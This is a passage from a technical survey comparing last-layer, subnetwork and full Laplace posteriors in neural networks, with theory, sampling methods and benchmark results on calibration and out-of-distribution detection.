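The first term measures how badly the kernel fits the deviations from the mean. The log-determinant penalises a kernel that spreads its probability over too many possible datasets. For the last-layer posterior, $K$ contains only the feature term of the kernel, and for the full posterior it also contains the term from the earlier layers.

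The link between low free energy and better uncertainty estimates has been argued for but not proved. Wilson and colleagues argue that if the free energy is low, the functions with high posterior probability fit the data better, so the disagreement among those functions about a new input should be a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They also cite a 2020 result by Fong and Holmes that relates the marginal likelihood to cross-validation over all possible ways of holding out training points. That result concerns prediction on inputs like the training data.

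The theorem concerns a fully connected network with random weights. The number of training examples and the width of every layer tend to infinity together, in fixed proportions. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU, and the inputs must be nearly orthogonal to each other. The targets are independent draws from a standard Gaussian and do not depend on the inputs. Under these conditions, the free energy per example converges to a limit for each kernel.

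For Gaussian inputs this limit is at least $(1+\ln 2\pi)/2\approx1.419$, the entropy of a standard Gaussian. This is expected, because when the targets are pure noise of variance 1, the best possible model predicts that same noise distribution. A kernel does well to the extent that its predictions match this distribution.

If the layers are much wider than the dataset is large, both kernels reach the minimum for a suitable $\lambda$, as long as the assumed noise variance $\tau^2$ is below 1. If the data far outnumber the width, only the full kernel reaches it, again for a suitable $\lambda$. The limit for the last-layer kernel in that case is

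$$\frac12\Bigl(\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\ln\tau^2+\ln2\pi\Bigr),$$

which is 1.57 for $\tau^2=0.5$, 4.77 for 0.1 and 48.6 for 0.01. Wilson and colleagues note that the data-rich regime is common in practice. ImageNet has about 626 training images for each of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

The difference comes from the rank of the kernels. A last-layer kernel's rank is at most the number of features, so it cannot give each of many examples its own independent variation. The full kernel draws on far more weights, and in the limit its spectrum behaves as if it contained a multiple of the identity matrix, which acts just like extra observation noise. The full kernel's advantage in this regime is therefore that it can make up for a noise variance that was set too low. At the true value, $\tau^2=1$, the formula for the last-layer kernel also gives 1.419, an exception that the statement of the theorem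 omits. A user who tuned the noise would see no difference between the kernels in this limit.

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the full kernel still has the lower free energy after training. They trained small networks on Gaussian data and on targets from a sine function, with the noise variance set to 0.001, and recomputed the free energy during training. The last-layer kernel's free energy was much higher than the full kernel's at the start and lower at the end. The same reversal occurred on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a set of tabular regression problems. The data-fit term of the free energy fell to zero during training, while the log-determinant term hardly changed and was lower for the last layer.

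This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. After training, the prior mean $m$ is the trained network, which has already fitted the targets, so the data-fit term vanishes for any kernel and only the log-determinant affects the comparison. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so its log-determinant is at least as large at equal $\lambda$ and $\tau^2$. By the same measure, a zero kernel, which means no weight uncertainty, would score better than both. Wilson and colleagues also computed the data-fit term with a zero prior mean, which partly avoids using the targets twice, and it still decreased.

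They cite an earlier proof that, for a network with one hidden layer trained with small gradient steps, training leaves the distribution of the kernels' eigenvalues unchanged in this limit. Their theorem would then hold for a trained network applied to a new task with noise targets. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover commonly used optimisers, and that their assumptions keep the results from applying directly to trained networks on realistic data.

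### Distance from the full posterior and fit to the data

Raha and colleagues prove that a last-layer posterior always loses variance, while Wilson and colleagues conclude that the full posterior offers no meaningful advantage. Both can be right, because the first result concerns the distance to the full posterior and the second concerns the probability of the data. These two measures diverge in the model with two weights.

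Let $r$ be the difference between the single training target and the prior mean. Under the prior, the target has variance $1+1+1=3$ in the full model, from two weights and the noise, and variance 2 in the restricted model, which has one weight. If $r=1$, the free energy is 1.63 for the full model and 1.52 for the restricted one, so the restricted model fits better. If $r=3$, the free energies are 2.97 and 3.52, so the full model fits better. The two are equal at $|r|\approx1.56$. For every $r$, the restricted posterior's predictive variance is no larger than the full posterior's at any input, consistent with the inequality.

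The free energy in this example depends only on the training input, where the gradient is $(1,1)$. At an input with gradient $(1,-1)$, the full posterior's variance is 2 and the restricted one's is 1/2, and the training target gives no evidence about which is closer to the truth. The full posterior's variance there comes entirely from the prior, so checking it would require observing targets at such inputs.

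## Experiments that compare restricted and full posteriors

Measuring what a restriction loses requires the full posterior of the same trained network, which the restriction is meant to avoid computing. Published comparisons therefore use small networks, use very few training examples, or draw samples instead of storing a covariance matrix. Their conclusions conflict. Raha and colleagues find that a last-layer posterior misses variance that better-chosen weights would keep, while Wilson and colleagues find no practical difference between the last layer and the whole network. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how each group set the scale of the prior and in what it scored.

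### Making the full posterior computable

The full covariance of a network with 2,600 weights takes 27 MB, which is small enough to invert on a laptop. For larger networks, Raha and colleagues use the Gaussian-process form, in which the matrix to invert has one row for each output of each training example, and they build it from only 2,000 training examples. For their largest network, a ResNet-110 with 1.73 million weights and a single output, that matrix takes 16 MB, but the gradients used to compute it take 14 GB. A ten-class network needs ten rows per image, and for a ten-class ResNet-32, 2,000 images did not fit on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, so they used 500.

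The small sample also changes the posterior, because 2,000 examples with one output each constrain at most 2,000 directions in weight space. In more than 99.8% of directions, the "full posterior" of the ResNet-110 is the same as the prior.

Wilson and colleagues avoid the matrix altogether. Their method, LinearSampling, turns each posterior sample into a small training run:

1. Draw starting weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with variance $\eta^2$.
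2. From that start, run gradient descent on the linearised network to minimise the squared error on the training set. In regression the targets are the labels, and in classification they are the trained network's own logits.
3. Keep the resulting linearised network as one sample.
4. Repeat, and take the variance of the predictions across samples.

This works because gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the outputs on the training inputs. In every other direction they keep their random starting values. Let $J_X$ be the stacked Jacobian of the training inputs and $J_X^+$ its pseudoinverse. At convergence, the variance of the predictions for an input $x$ is

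$$\eta^2\,J(x)\bigl(I - J_X^+J_X\bigr)J(x)^\top,$$

which is the variance of the linearised posterior with $\lambda = 1/\eta^2$, in the limit of zero observation noise. To sample a last-layer posterior, one runs the same procedure on the last layer's weights alone.

Zero noise is awkward for a last layer, which usually has far fewer features than training examples. If the features are linearly independent over the training set, the training outputs determine every last-layer weight, so gradient descent converges to the same point from any start and the variance is zero everywhere. Wilson and colleagues respond that trained features are nearly dependent. Most of the singular values they computed, divided by the largest, fell between the rounding errors of 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

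Gradient descent barely moves along such weak directions before it stops. If each step multiplies the random component in some direction by 0.999, 37% of it remains after a thousand steps, and if the factor is 0.99999, 99% remains. The width of the sampled last-layer posterior therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, which take the place of observation noise in the ordinary formula.

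Two other methods approximate the full posterior with a small matrix. One is ELLA (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022), which uses the Nyström method. It computes the kernel matrix for a small sample of training inputs and takes its leading eigenvectors. It uses these to build a short feature vector for any input, so that inner products of the feature vectors approximate the full kernel. Bayesian linear regression on the feature vectors then approximates the full posterior.

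VaLLA, a variational method that Ortega, Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato proposed in 2024, summarises the training set with a modest number of learned inducing points and keeps the trained network's output as the mean. Wilson and colleagues wanted samples from the linearised posterior itself and used neither ELLA nor VaLLA. If either method stood in for the full posterior, an error in its approximation could be mistaken for a difference between the full and restricted posteriors.

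### Small networks, exact matrices

Daxberger and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in their subnetwork paper. They trained a network with 2,600 weights on a one-dimensional regression task whose training points lie in separate clusters. A good posterior should be uncertain in the gap between clusters, where many curves fit the data equally well. They computed the full posterior exactly and compared it with full-covariance posteriors over subsets of the weights chosen by the Wasserstein rule or at random.

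At small subset sizes, the Wasserstein subsets preserved more of the uncertainty than random ones. Daxberger and colleagues concluded that crude approximations are much less harmful when selecting the weights than when computing the posterior over them.

This evidence consists of plots for one small problem. The rescaled prior precision gives a subset of 26 weights a prior variance a hundred times that of the full network, so the width of the bands depends on both the restriction to a subset and the wider prior.

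Daxberger and colleagues also used small tabular datasets to test how best to use limited resources for inference. A posterior over part of a large network gave better predictions than a posterior over all of a smaller one. This supports using subnetworks in practice, but it doesn't show that the subnetwork posterior matched the large network's full posterior. The trained network supplies the mean prediction, so a larger network that fits better will score better under almost any reasonable variance.

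### The gap at a fixed prior

Raha and colleagues directly measured how closely restricted posteriors match the full posterior. The full and restricted posteriors have the same mean at every input, so the Wasserstein distance between their predictions is the difference between their standard deviations, $|\sigma_{\text{full}}(x) - \sigma_{\mathcal S}(x)|$. They averaged this distance over test inputs for subsets of 50 to 10,000 weights and ran the song and image experiments below with ten random seeds each.

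The regression task was YearPredictionMSD, predicting a song's release year from 90 audio features. The network had three hidden layers of 200 units and 98,801 weights. The gap fell sharply with subset size for Gradient-Laplace, which keeps the weights with the largest average squared gradients, and for Greedy-Laplace, which also avoids redundant ones. It changed much less for subsets of the weights with the smallest curvature or those nearest the output. The last layer has 201 weights, and well-chosen subsets of similar size performed as well or better.

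The image task was to classify CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes, using a ResNet-110 with a single output. Greedy-Laplace had a smaller gap to the full posterior than Gradient-Laplace, most clearly for medium and large subsets. The two methods were nearly tied on a ResNet-20 with 271,889 weights, and the difference grew with the size of the network. On the three smaller ResNets, both methods had gaps about a tenth as large as those of the diagonal baselines at every subset size. In the ten-class version, subsets much smaller than the last layer's 650 weights came as close to the full posterior as the last layer did.

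A supplementary test on four small tabular datasets included KFAC over all the weights. Moderately sized subsets of the weights, with their full covariance, were at least as close to the full posterior as KFAC was, which supports the original argument for subnetworks.

The experiments rank the selection rules convincingly, but the size of the gap between the restricted and full posteriors is harder to interpret. Raha and colleagues fixed the prior precision at 1 for every method, which makes some gap inevitable. Tuning the prior for the restricted posterior would close part of it.

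Using only 2,000 training examples also favours the gradient rules. When there is little data, the restricted variance is close to its value under the prior, $\sum_{d\in\mathcal S} g_d(x)^2/\lambda$, where $g_d(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight $d$. Gradient-Laplace picks the weights that make this sum largest on average. With all 463,715 training songs, the data would determine many more directions, and each would contribute about the same small amount to the average variance, so the advantage of picking large gradients might be much smaller.

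Raha and colleagues also report how often 95% intervals contain the output of a reference network, which they treat as the right value. For the songs, the reference was a network of the same architecture that they trained for longer on the full training set. For the images, it was a larger classifier with 94.8% accuracy on the ten-class task. Each interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the trained network's output.

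On the song data, the two gradient-based methods approached the coverage of a deep ensemble once the subset was large enough, while the smallest-curvature rule covered too little at every size. The methods ranked similarly on the images. All the methods centre their intervals on the same prediction, so a method with wider intervals at every input covers at least as much. The coverage test therefore repeats the comparison of standard deviations in another form. It is also a weak test of calibration in the usual sense, because a reference network that learned from the same songs may make the same mistakes as the trained network.

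### Nine tabular datasets

Wilson and colleagues sampled the full and last-layer posteriors on nine tabular regression problems, then searched separately for the prior scale that gave each the lowest ECE on validation data. In regression, ECE measures the difference between the stated and observed coverage of intervals. After tuning, both posteriors had a test ECE of 0.012 or less on every dataset, so ECE could hardly distinguish them.

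The other measure was NLL, and the last layer did better on seven of the nine datasets. The final column of the table below, calculated from the paper's root-mean-square errors, gives the NLL of a forecaster that is as accurate as the last-layer posterior but predicts the same variance, equal to its mean squared test error, for every input.

| Dataset | Full posterior | Last layer | Constant variance |
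|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −2.400 | −2.560 | −2.67 |
| Kin8nm | −0.796 | −0.832 | −0.90 |
| Protein | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.04 |
| Concrete | −0.316 | −0.561 | −0.67 |
| Naval | −2.546 | −2.656 | −2.80 |
| CCPP | −0.885 | −0.902 | −0.91 |
| Wine | 0.284 | 0.309 | 0.27 |
| Yacht | −1.561 | −2.197 | −2.65 |
| Song | 0.646 | 0.397 | 0.31 |

The constant-variance column is $\ln(\text{RMSE}) + \tfrac12$, which leaves out the term $\tfrac12\ln 2\pi \approx 0.92$. PyTorch's Gaussian loss omits this term by default, and the published values make sense only if they omit it too. If they included it, nearly every posterior would beat the constant forecast by about 0.9, which is implausible.

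The constant forecast has the lowest NLL in every row. Its variance is set from the test error, which is an unfair advantage, but a variance estimated from validation data would usually come close. On these datasets, an input-dependent variance did not improve the average likelihood, whether it came from all the weights or from the last layer, so the tie between the two posteriors is weak evidence that the last layer is sufficient.

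The zero-noise assumption probably explains part of this. LinearSampling represents only epistemic uncertainty, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. But in regression, most of the error on ordinary inputs comes from noise and from the network's misfit. The tuned epistemic variance has to account for these errors too, but it is smallest where training data are dense, even if the noise there is as large as elsewhere.

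The two posteriors also make slightly different mean predictions, because the sampling run fits the labels again. On Energy, the last-layer samples had a root-mean-square error of 0.042, compared with 0.047 for the full posterior, so part of the difference in NLL comes from accuracy.

### Image classifiers and a score that measures ranking

For classification, Wilson and colleagues argue that ECE, NLL and the usual AUROC scores are flawed measures of uncertainty or largely measure the quality of the predictions. Their main score, VARROC, is the AUROC from ranking inputs by the variance of the predicted class's softmax probability across posterior samples. One version measures how well this variance separates wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary test data, and the other measures how well it separates OOD inputs from correctly classified ordinary ones. They also report variants that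 replace the variance with mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the samples' predictions.

The table also gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as a check on the size of the variance, computed after rescaling each posterior's variance on 2,000 images held out from the test set.

| Network and data | NLL: full / last layer | VARROC, errors: full / last layer | VARROC, OOD: full / last layer |
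|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, FashionMNIST | 0.208 / 0.215 | 0.921 / 0.919 | 0.977 / 0.965 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.240 / 0.243 | 0.906 / 0.922 | 0.896 / 0.896 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.052 / 1.046 | 0.770 / 0.826 | 0.792 / 0.838 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.961 / 0.963 | 0.813 / 0.811 | 0.796 / 0.773 |

When each posterior has its own scale, the full and last-layer posteriors have nearly identical NLL on ordinary images. This is the study's most useful result for practitioners, because it concerns the size of the uncertainty and comes from networks of realistic size. The ranking scores vary more. The last layer does clearly better on CIFAR-100, while the full posterior detects OOD inputs better on ImageNet. With LeNet, a much smaller network, on FashionMNIST, the full posterior scored 0.946 on OOD inputs and the last layer 0.887. Averaged over all eight pairings of network and dataset,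 the two posteriors differ by about 1% on each of the two VARROC scores, with the full posterior ahead on one and the last layer ahead on the other.

VARROC is poorly suited to detecting a difference between the two posteriors. With two classes, a predicted probability $p$ and a small logit variance $s^2$, the variance of the softmax probability is approximately

$$p^2(1-p)^2\,s^2.$$

At the same $s^2$, an input with $p=0.6$ scores about 590 times as high as one with $p=0.99$. The first factor comes from the trained network, which the full and last-layer posteriors share, so only $s^2$ depends on the posterior. Unless logit variances differ enormously between inputs, the score mostly ranks inputs by the network's confidence. Wilson and colleagues' tables don't include a score for the plain network's softmax probabilities, so they don't show how much the posterior variance adds.

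Sampling error also makes the comparison less precise, because most of the image experiments used ten samples, and a variance estimated from ten Gaussian samples has a relative standard error of about 47%. VARROC is an AUROC, so it does not change if the variance is too small by the same factor for every input. It therefore cannot detect the uniform part of the underestimation that the theory predicts.

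The settings for Wilson and colleagues' illustrative plots show that underestimation. In a one-dimensional regression problem, they multiplied the variance by 200 for the full posterior and by 2,000 for the last layer to bring both "in line with the scale of the problem". In two small classification problems, they gave the last layer a prior variance about five times the full posterior's in one and about seven times in the other. The two posteriors look alike in the plots partly because the last layer had a wider prior.

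The comparison also included last-layer Laplace with KFAC and hyperparameters chosen by marginal likelihood, which is close to what most users run. Its NLL on CIFAR-10 was 0.272, worse than the 0.243 of the sampled last-layer posterior. The gap may come from choosing the scale by marginal likelihood rather than on held-out images, though the two methods also use different curvature.

### GPT-2 on film reviews

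The largest network in the study is GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Wilson and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then measured how well the softmax variance identified misclassified reviews. Over five runs, the full posterior scored 0.842 (standard deviation 0.015) and the last-layer posterior scored 0.823 (standard deviation 0.025). On the same graphics card, the full posterior took 2.55 hours and used 71 GB of memory, while the last-layer posterior took 0.26 hours and used 21 GB.

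They correctly report no statistical difference, but five runs can only rule out a large one. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the full posterior's advantage would be about −0.01 to 0.05. The problem has two classes, so the formula above applies directly, and the score depends heavily on the confidence that both posteriors take from the same model.

The savings in time and memory are much clearer, although they are specific to sampling. On ImageNet, the last-layer version of LinearSampling took 10.7 hours, against 22 hours for the full posterior. It still took that long because it passed over the training images several times, whereas a KFAC last-layer posterior needs only one pass.

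### Tabular results that favour a correction

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also studied tabular regression, and their results are less favourable to the plain last layer. Their method, Rich-BLL, widens the last layer's prior to imitate the contribution of the earlier layers. They tested it on five datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The table gives the test NLL averaged over 20 random seeds (lower is better).

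| Dataset | Plain last layer | Rich-BLL | Variational last layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The correction helped on every dataset, and on Boston, Concrete and Energy the gains were much larger than the standard errors. The comparison does not include the full posterior, which appears only in a one-dimensional illustration. There, the plain last layer is too confident and Rich-BLL comes closer to the full posterior. The table therefore shows that the plain last layer was too weak in this set-up, but not whether the full posterior would have done better still.

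How the experimenters set the prior probably matters here. In their appendix, they describe estimating the noise variance from validation error or choosing it from a small grid, but they don't mention tuning the prior scale. They also centred the regression targets without dividing them by their standard deviation, so a prior variance of 1 means something different for concrete strength in megapascals than for wine ratings on a ten-point scale.

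A forecaster who states a variance 2.5 times too small for every input loses 0.29, which equals the gap on Concrete, so an error in the scale of the variance could account for the whole gap. Wilson and colleagues' search over prior scales would have removed most of such an error before the comparison. The variational last layer, whose covariance adapts during training, closes about two thirds of the gap on Concrete and all of it on Energy without any uncertainty in the earlier layers.

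| | Prior scale | Observation noise | Full posterior | What the main score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raha and colleagues | 1 for every method | Error of the trained network | Exact, from 2,000 examples | Size of the variance |
| Wilson and colleagues | Separate for each method | Zero | Samples | Ranking of inputs, or NLL and ECE after tuning |
| Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues | No tuning described | Estimated or tuned on validation data | One illustration only | NLL, and ranking on one dataset |

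Scale does not fully explain the difference between the plain last layer and Rich-BLL. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also trained networks on red wines and used the predictive variance to detect white wines as OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.88 for the plain last layer and 0.96 for Rich-BLL. Multiplying every variance by the same constant does not change the AUROC, so the two methods must have ranked the wines differently. This test is more sensitive than VARROC because in regression the variance itself is the score, with no softmax factor to hide a difference between two posteriors.

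The variational last layer reached 0.95 on the same task. Separating these wines well therefore does not require uncertainty in the earlier layers, although training with the variational objective also changes the features. A different ratio of prior precision to data precision might also have improved the plain last layer, because that ratio affects the order of the variances as well as their size. None of the three studies compared the raw variances of the full and last-layer posteriors on unfamiliar inputs after tuning the prior and the noise separately for each.

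## Benchmarks on images and shifted data

Few studies have the full posterior of an image classifier for comparison, so most tests compare a restricted posterior with the plain trained network, temperature scaling, deep ensembles, and Bayesian methods that cover all the weights. These tests can show whether a last-layer or subnetwork posterior improves on the plain network. They show little about how much uncertainty the restriction loses, because a restricted posterior can outperform every other method tested and still fall well short of the full posterior.

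### Noise, letters and house numbers

In 2020, Kristiadi and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on classifiers for four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the rest. They compared last-layer Laplace with the plain network, temperature scaling, and diagonal and KFAC Laplace approximations over all the layers. They also tested the classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. Some came from other collections, such as handwritten letters for the digit classifier. Others were images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000, which test whether the two-class theorem about distant inputs carries over to ten or more classes.

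The table gives the mean confidence in per cent and, for unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC in brackets.

| Test images | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on MNIST:* digits | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| letters | 82.3 (0.892) | 87.6 (0.889) | 70.2 (0.920) | 54.5 (0.877) | 58.7 (0.896) |
| scaled noise | 100.0 (0.001) | 100.0 (0.068) | 99.9 (0.096) | 84.9 (0.537) | 55.6 (0.973) |
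| *Trained on CIFAR-10:* photographs | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| house numbers | 62.5 (0.958) | 54.6 (0.961) | 45.9 (0.964) | 43.3 (0.955) | 43.0 (0.948) |
| scaled noise | 98.7 (0.109) | 98.4 (0.100) | 17.4 (1.000) | 60.7 (0.896) | 61.8 (0.876) |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer posterior had a confidence of 17.4% on noise, close to the 10% that a network with no basis for an answer should have, and it separated noise from photographs perfectly. It did about as well with the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On MNIST it failed, with a confidence of 99.9% on noise and an AUROC of 0.096, which means that it was usually less confident on digits than on noise. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well on scaled noise, but the MNIST result contradicts this. The result is compatible with their theorem, which covers two classes and guarantees only that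 the limiting confidence stays below 1. KFAC over all the layers did far better on the same noise, so here the uncertainty in the earlier layers, or the way of sampling it, mattered.

The noise test also favoured the Laplace methods. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance partly for high entropy on images of uniform noise, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs. The distant test images were also uniform noise, multiplied by a constant. Temperature scaling was tuned only on ordinary validation images. For the digit classifier, this made predictions sharper and raised confidence on letters from 82.3% to 87.6%.

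On natural images, the gains in AUROC were smaller, from 0.892 to 0.920 for letters and from 0.958 to 0.964 for house numbers. Temperature scaling alone reached 0.961 for house numbers.

The posterior that lowered confidence far from the data also lowered it near the data. In a two-class version of the experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues picked the pair of classes that the network confused most often, and confidence on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The probit formula cannot change the predicted class when there are only two, and a LeNet separates even similar digits almost perfectly, so the posterior must have made this classifier underconfident by about 20 percentage points.

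The all-layer columns represent the full posterior poorly. Kristiadi and colleagues computed them by drawing 20 sets of weights and running the original network with each, a procedure that Immer and colleagues later found to ruin accuracy. A ResNet-18 usually classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so an average confidence of 86.5% is clearly too low. Sampling also explains much of the difference in prediction time. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the plain network took 1.2 seconds, last-layer Laplace 1.7, diagonal Laplace 100 and KFAC 151. Fitting took 23 seconds for both the last-layer and diagonal methods and 78 for KFAC.

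Kristiadi and colleagues also trained networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer. These networks did well on the MNIST noise that last-layer Laplace had failed on, with a confidence of 58.6% and an AUROC of 0.997. However, the method requires retraining, and it was worse than last-layer Laplace at distinguishing CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers (AUROC 0.631 against 0.804).

### A subnetwork on rotated digits and corrupted photographs

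The following year, Daxberger and colleagues tested their subnetwork method on a ResNet-18, with 42,438 of its 11.2 million weights in the posterior. They trained on MNIST and tested on digits rotated by increasing angles, then trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The rivals were:

- the plain network;
- an ensemble of five networks;
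- SWAG and diagonal Laplace over all the weights;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions while switching off random units;
- VOGN, a variational method that learns an independent variance for every weight.

Every method lost accuracy quickly once the digits were rotated by more than 30 degrees. The subnetwork posterior had a better log-likelihood than every other method except VOGN, which was slightly better. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the subnetwork posterior had the best log-likelihood at every corruption strength, and VOGN did badly. The ensemble and SWAG were more accurate than the subnetwork posterior, which made the same errors as the plain network because linearised prediction leaves the mean unchanged.

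Almost any method that widens the predictions will score well on log-likelihood under heavy shift. Giving each of ten classes a probability of 10% yields an NLL of 2.30 at every angle and every strength of corruption, and a confident classifier whose accuracy has collapsed can easily do worse. The comparison did not include a last-layer posterior or temperature scaling, which widens the predictions with a single parameter.

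Daxberger and colleagues also tested a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size, which did substantially worse on both tests. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of weights matters. But if the random subnetwork used the prior precision tuned for the selected weights, it may have done worse partly because its predictive variance was too small, since weights with smaller gradients produce less variance under the same prior.

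Daxberger and colleagues also shrank the subnetwork from about 40,000 weights to 100. The log-likelihood declined smoothly, and with 1,000 weights the method was still competitive with the ensemble. It is surprising that so few of the network's 11 million weights matter at all. The prior probably explains part of this. They used the same hyperparameters at every size, and their method multiplies the prior precision by the share of weights kept. If this rule applied to their tuned value of 500, the prior variance was about 0.5 for the largest subnetwork and 220 for the smallest. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly leaves little curvature in the data term, so even 100 weights with such a wide prior could spread the logits a good deal.

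### Lower confidence, same ranking

Later in 2021, *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al.) compared its library's default, last-layer KFAC, with other methods, using a LeNet on MNIST and a Wide ResNet with about 2.7 million weights on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, the default had the lowest ECE and kept the plain network's accuracy. On rotated and corrupted images, the best method was a last-layer variant with a full covariance matrix built from the empirical Fisher, though it was slightly worse calibrated than the default on ordinary images.

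The results on out-of-distribution inputs are less favourable than described here. The table gives averages over images of house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 classes, all shown to the network trained on CIFAR-10. The memory figure for the empirical-Fisher variant is calculated from the size of its last layer.

| Method | Mean confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.1% | 0.921 | 11 MB |
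| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 | 12 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | 55.7% | 0.924 | 37 MB |
| Variational, all weights | 58.8% | 0.887 | 22 MB |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 69.4% | 0.906 | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 | 440 MB |
| Ensemble of five | 65.4% | 0.940 | 55 MB |

The last-layer posteriors lowered the confidence by 7 and 20 percentage points but barely changed the ranking, with changes in AUROC smaller than the reported spread of 0.005 between runs. On MNIST, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.965 to 0.962 for the default. Only the ensemble improved the AUROC, to 0.940 and 0.975, and it required five times the memory and training.

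In Daxberger and colleagues' experiments on separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, last-layer Laplace scored 0.919 and the plain network scored 0.918. They note that VOGN and Monte Carlo dropout had scored only 0.800 and 0.819 on this task in another paper. The difference between the papers therefore comes almost entirely from the networks and their training, not from the posterior.

Their search over design choices tests the restriction more directly. When they applied the Laplace approximation after training, restricting it to the last layer typically gave better results than using all the weights, because the all-weight version underfitted. At the same prior precision, a posterior over all the weights has more predictive variance, and on these networks the extra variance made the results worse. These benchmarks cannot show whether that variance would have helped with a better approximation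 than KFAC or the diagonal.

### How much one number can do

If a posterior gave every logit of every image the same variance, it would have exactly the same effect as temperature scaling, and tuning the prior precision on validation data would amount to tuning the temperature. This would improve the ECE of an overconfident network and lower its confidence on unfamiliar images, even though the posterior added no information about any particular image. A last-layer posterior is therefore worth its extra complexity only if its variances differ between images in a useful way. A benchmark can detect this only if it includes temperature scaling as a baseline or measures something that a single temperature cannot change.

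In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 18 methods, including last-layer Laplace, on ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned each method on validation data and ran the best settings with five random seeds. Last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling both reduced the ECE drastically, but their uncertainty estimates separated wrong predictions from right ones only as well as the plain network's. A constant rescaling of the logits would produce this pattern. The pattern does not prove that the Laplace variances were constant, but any variation among them did not help identify the network's mistakes.

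The same benchmark shows why a good calibration score should not be taken to mean good uncertainty estimates in general. Evidential methods, which train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were the best at ranking errors, but they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared at similar accuracy. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, was the best at detecting corrupted images but could not rank errors on ordinary ones. It had been tuned on the same corruptions used in the test, and its lead disappeared at the next level of severity. Calibration on the test distribution, detection of unfamiliar inputs and accuracy are separate goals, and a method can improve on one while getting worse on another.

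Most of the evidence for restricted posteriors comes from CIFAR-10 and may not transfer to other datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues ran the same 13 tasks on ImageNet and, with a different network, on CIFAR-10. On nine of the tasks, the methods ranked substantially differently on the two datasets (a rank correlation of 0.5 or less). The methods' calibration held up under mild image corruption on ImageNet but often did not on CIFAR-10.

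Even on CIFAR-10, the reported ECE of last-layer Laplace varies between papers. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reported 0.044 for last-layer Laplace and 0.029 for Rich-BLL. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, measured 0.018 for plain last-layer Laplace on one Wide ResNet and 0.016 on a larger one, after tuning the prior precision over a grid of 21 values. Because the networks differ, these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that the choice of network and the tuning can change the ECE by more than Rich-BLL's correction does.

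### New cameras, new countries, new hospitals

Rotated digits and added blur are artificial shifts, whereas WILDS collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data or satellite images from later years. Daxberger and colleagues applied last-layer Laplace to the collection's own pretrained networks on five of these datasets, which cover tumours, land use, online comments, product reviews and the wealth of African regions. They tuned both the prior precision and the temperature by minimising the NLL on unshifted validation data.

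Laplace was much better calibrated than the plain networks and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. If the last layer's variance rose on unfamiliar hospitals and regions, Laplace should have beaten a constant temperature there, but Daxberger and colleagues claim only that it was competitive. For a user who wants calibrated probabilities under such shift, the study supports either Laplace or temperature scaling. Temperature scaling does not apply to regression, so it was not compared with Laplace on the wealth data. The ensembles were unusual because their members were WILDS networks trained by different methods, some of them designed for shifted data.

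Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared a wider range of Bayesian methods on six of the WILDS datasets. Last-layer Laplace was the only Laplace variant they tested. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on every dataset except the wealth data. They measured calibration with a signed version of the ECE, which sums accuracy minus confidence over the bins without taking absolute values, so a negative result means overconfidence.

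| Dataset | Task and shift | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 animal species, new camera locations | Best calibrated of the single-network methods |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of land use, later years | Overconfident, and less accurate than the other methods |
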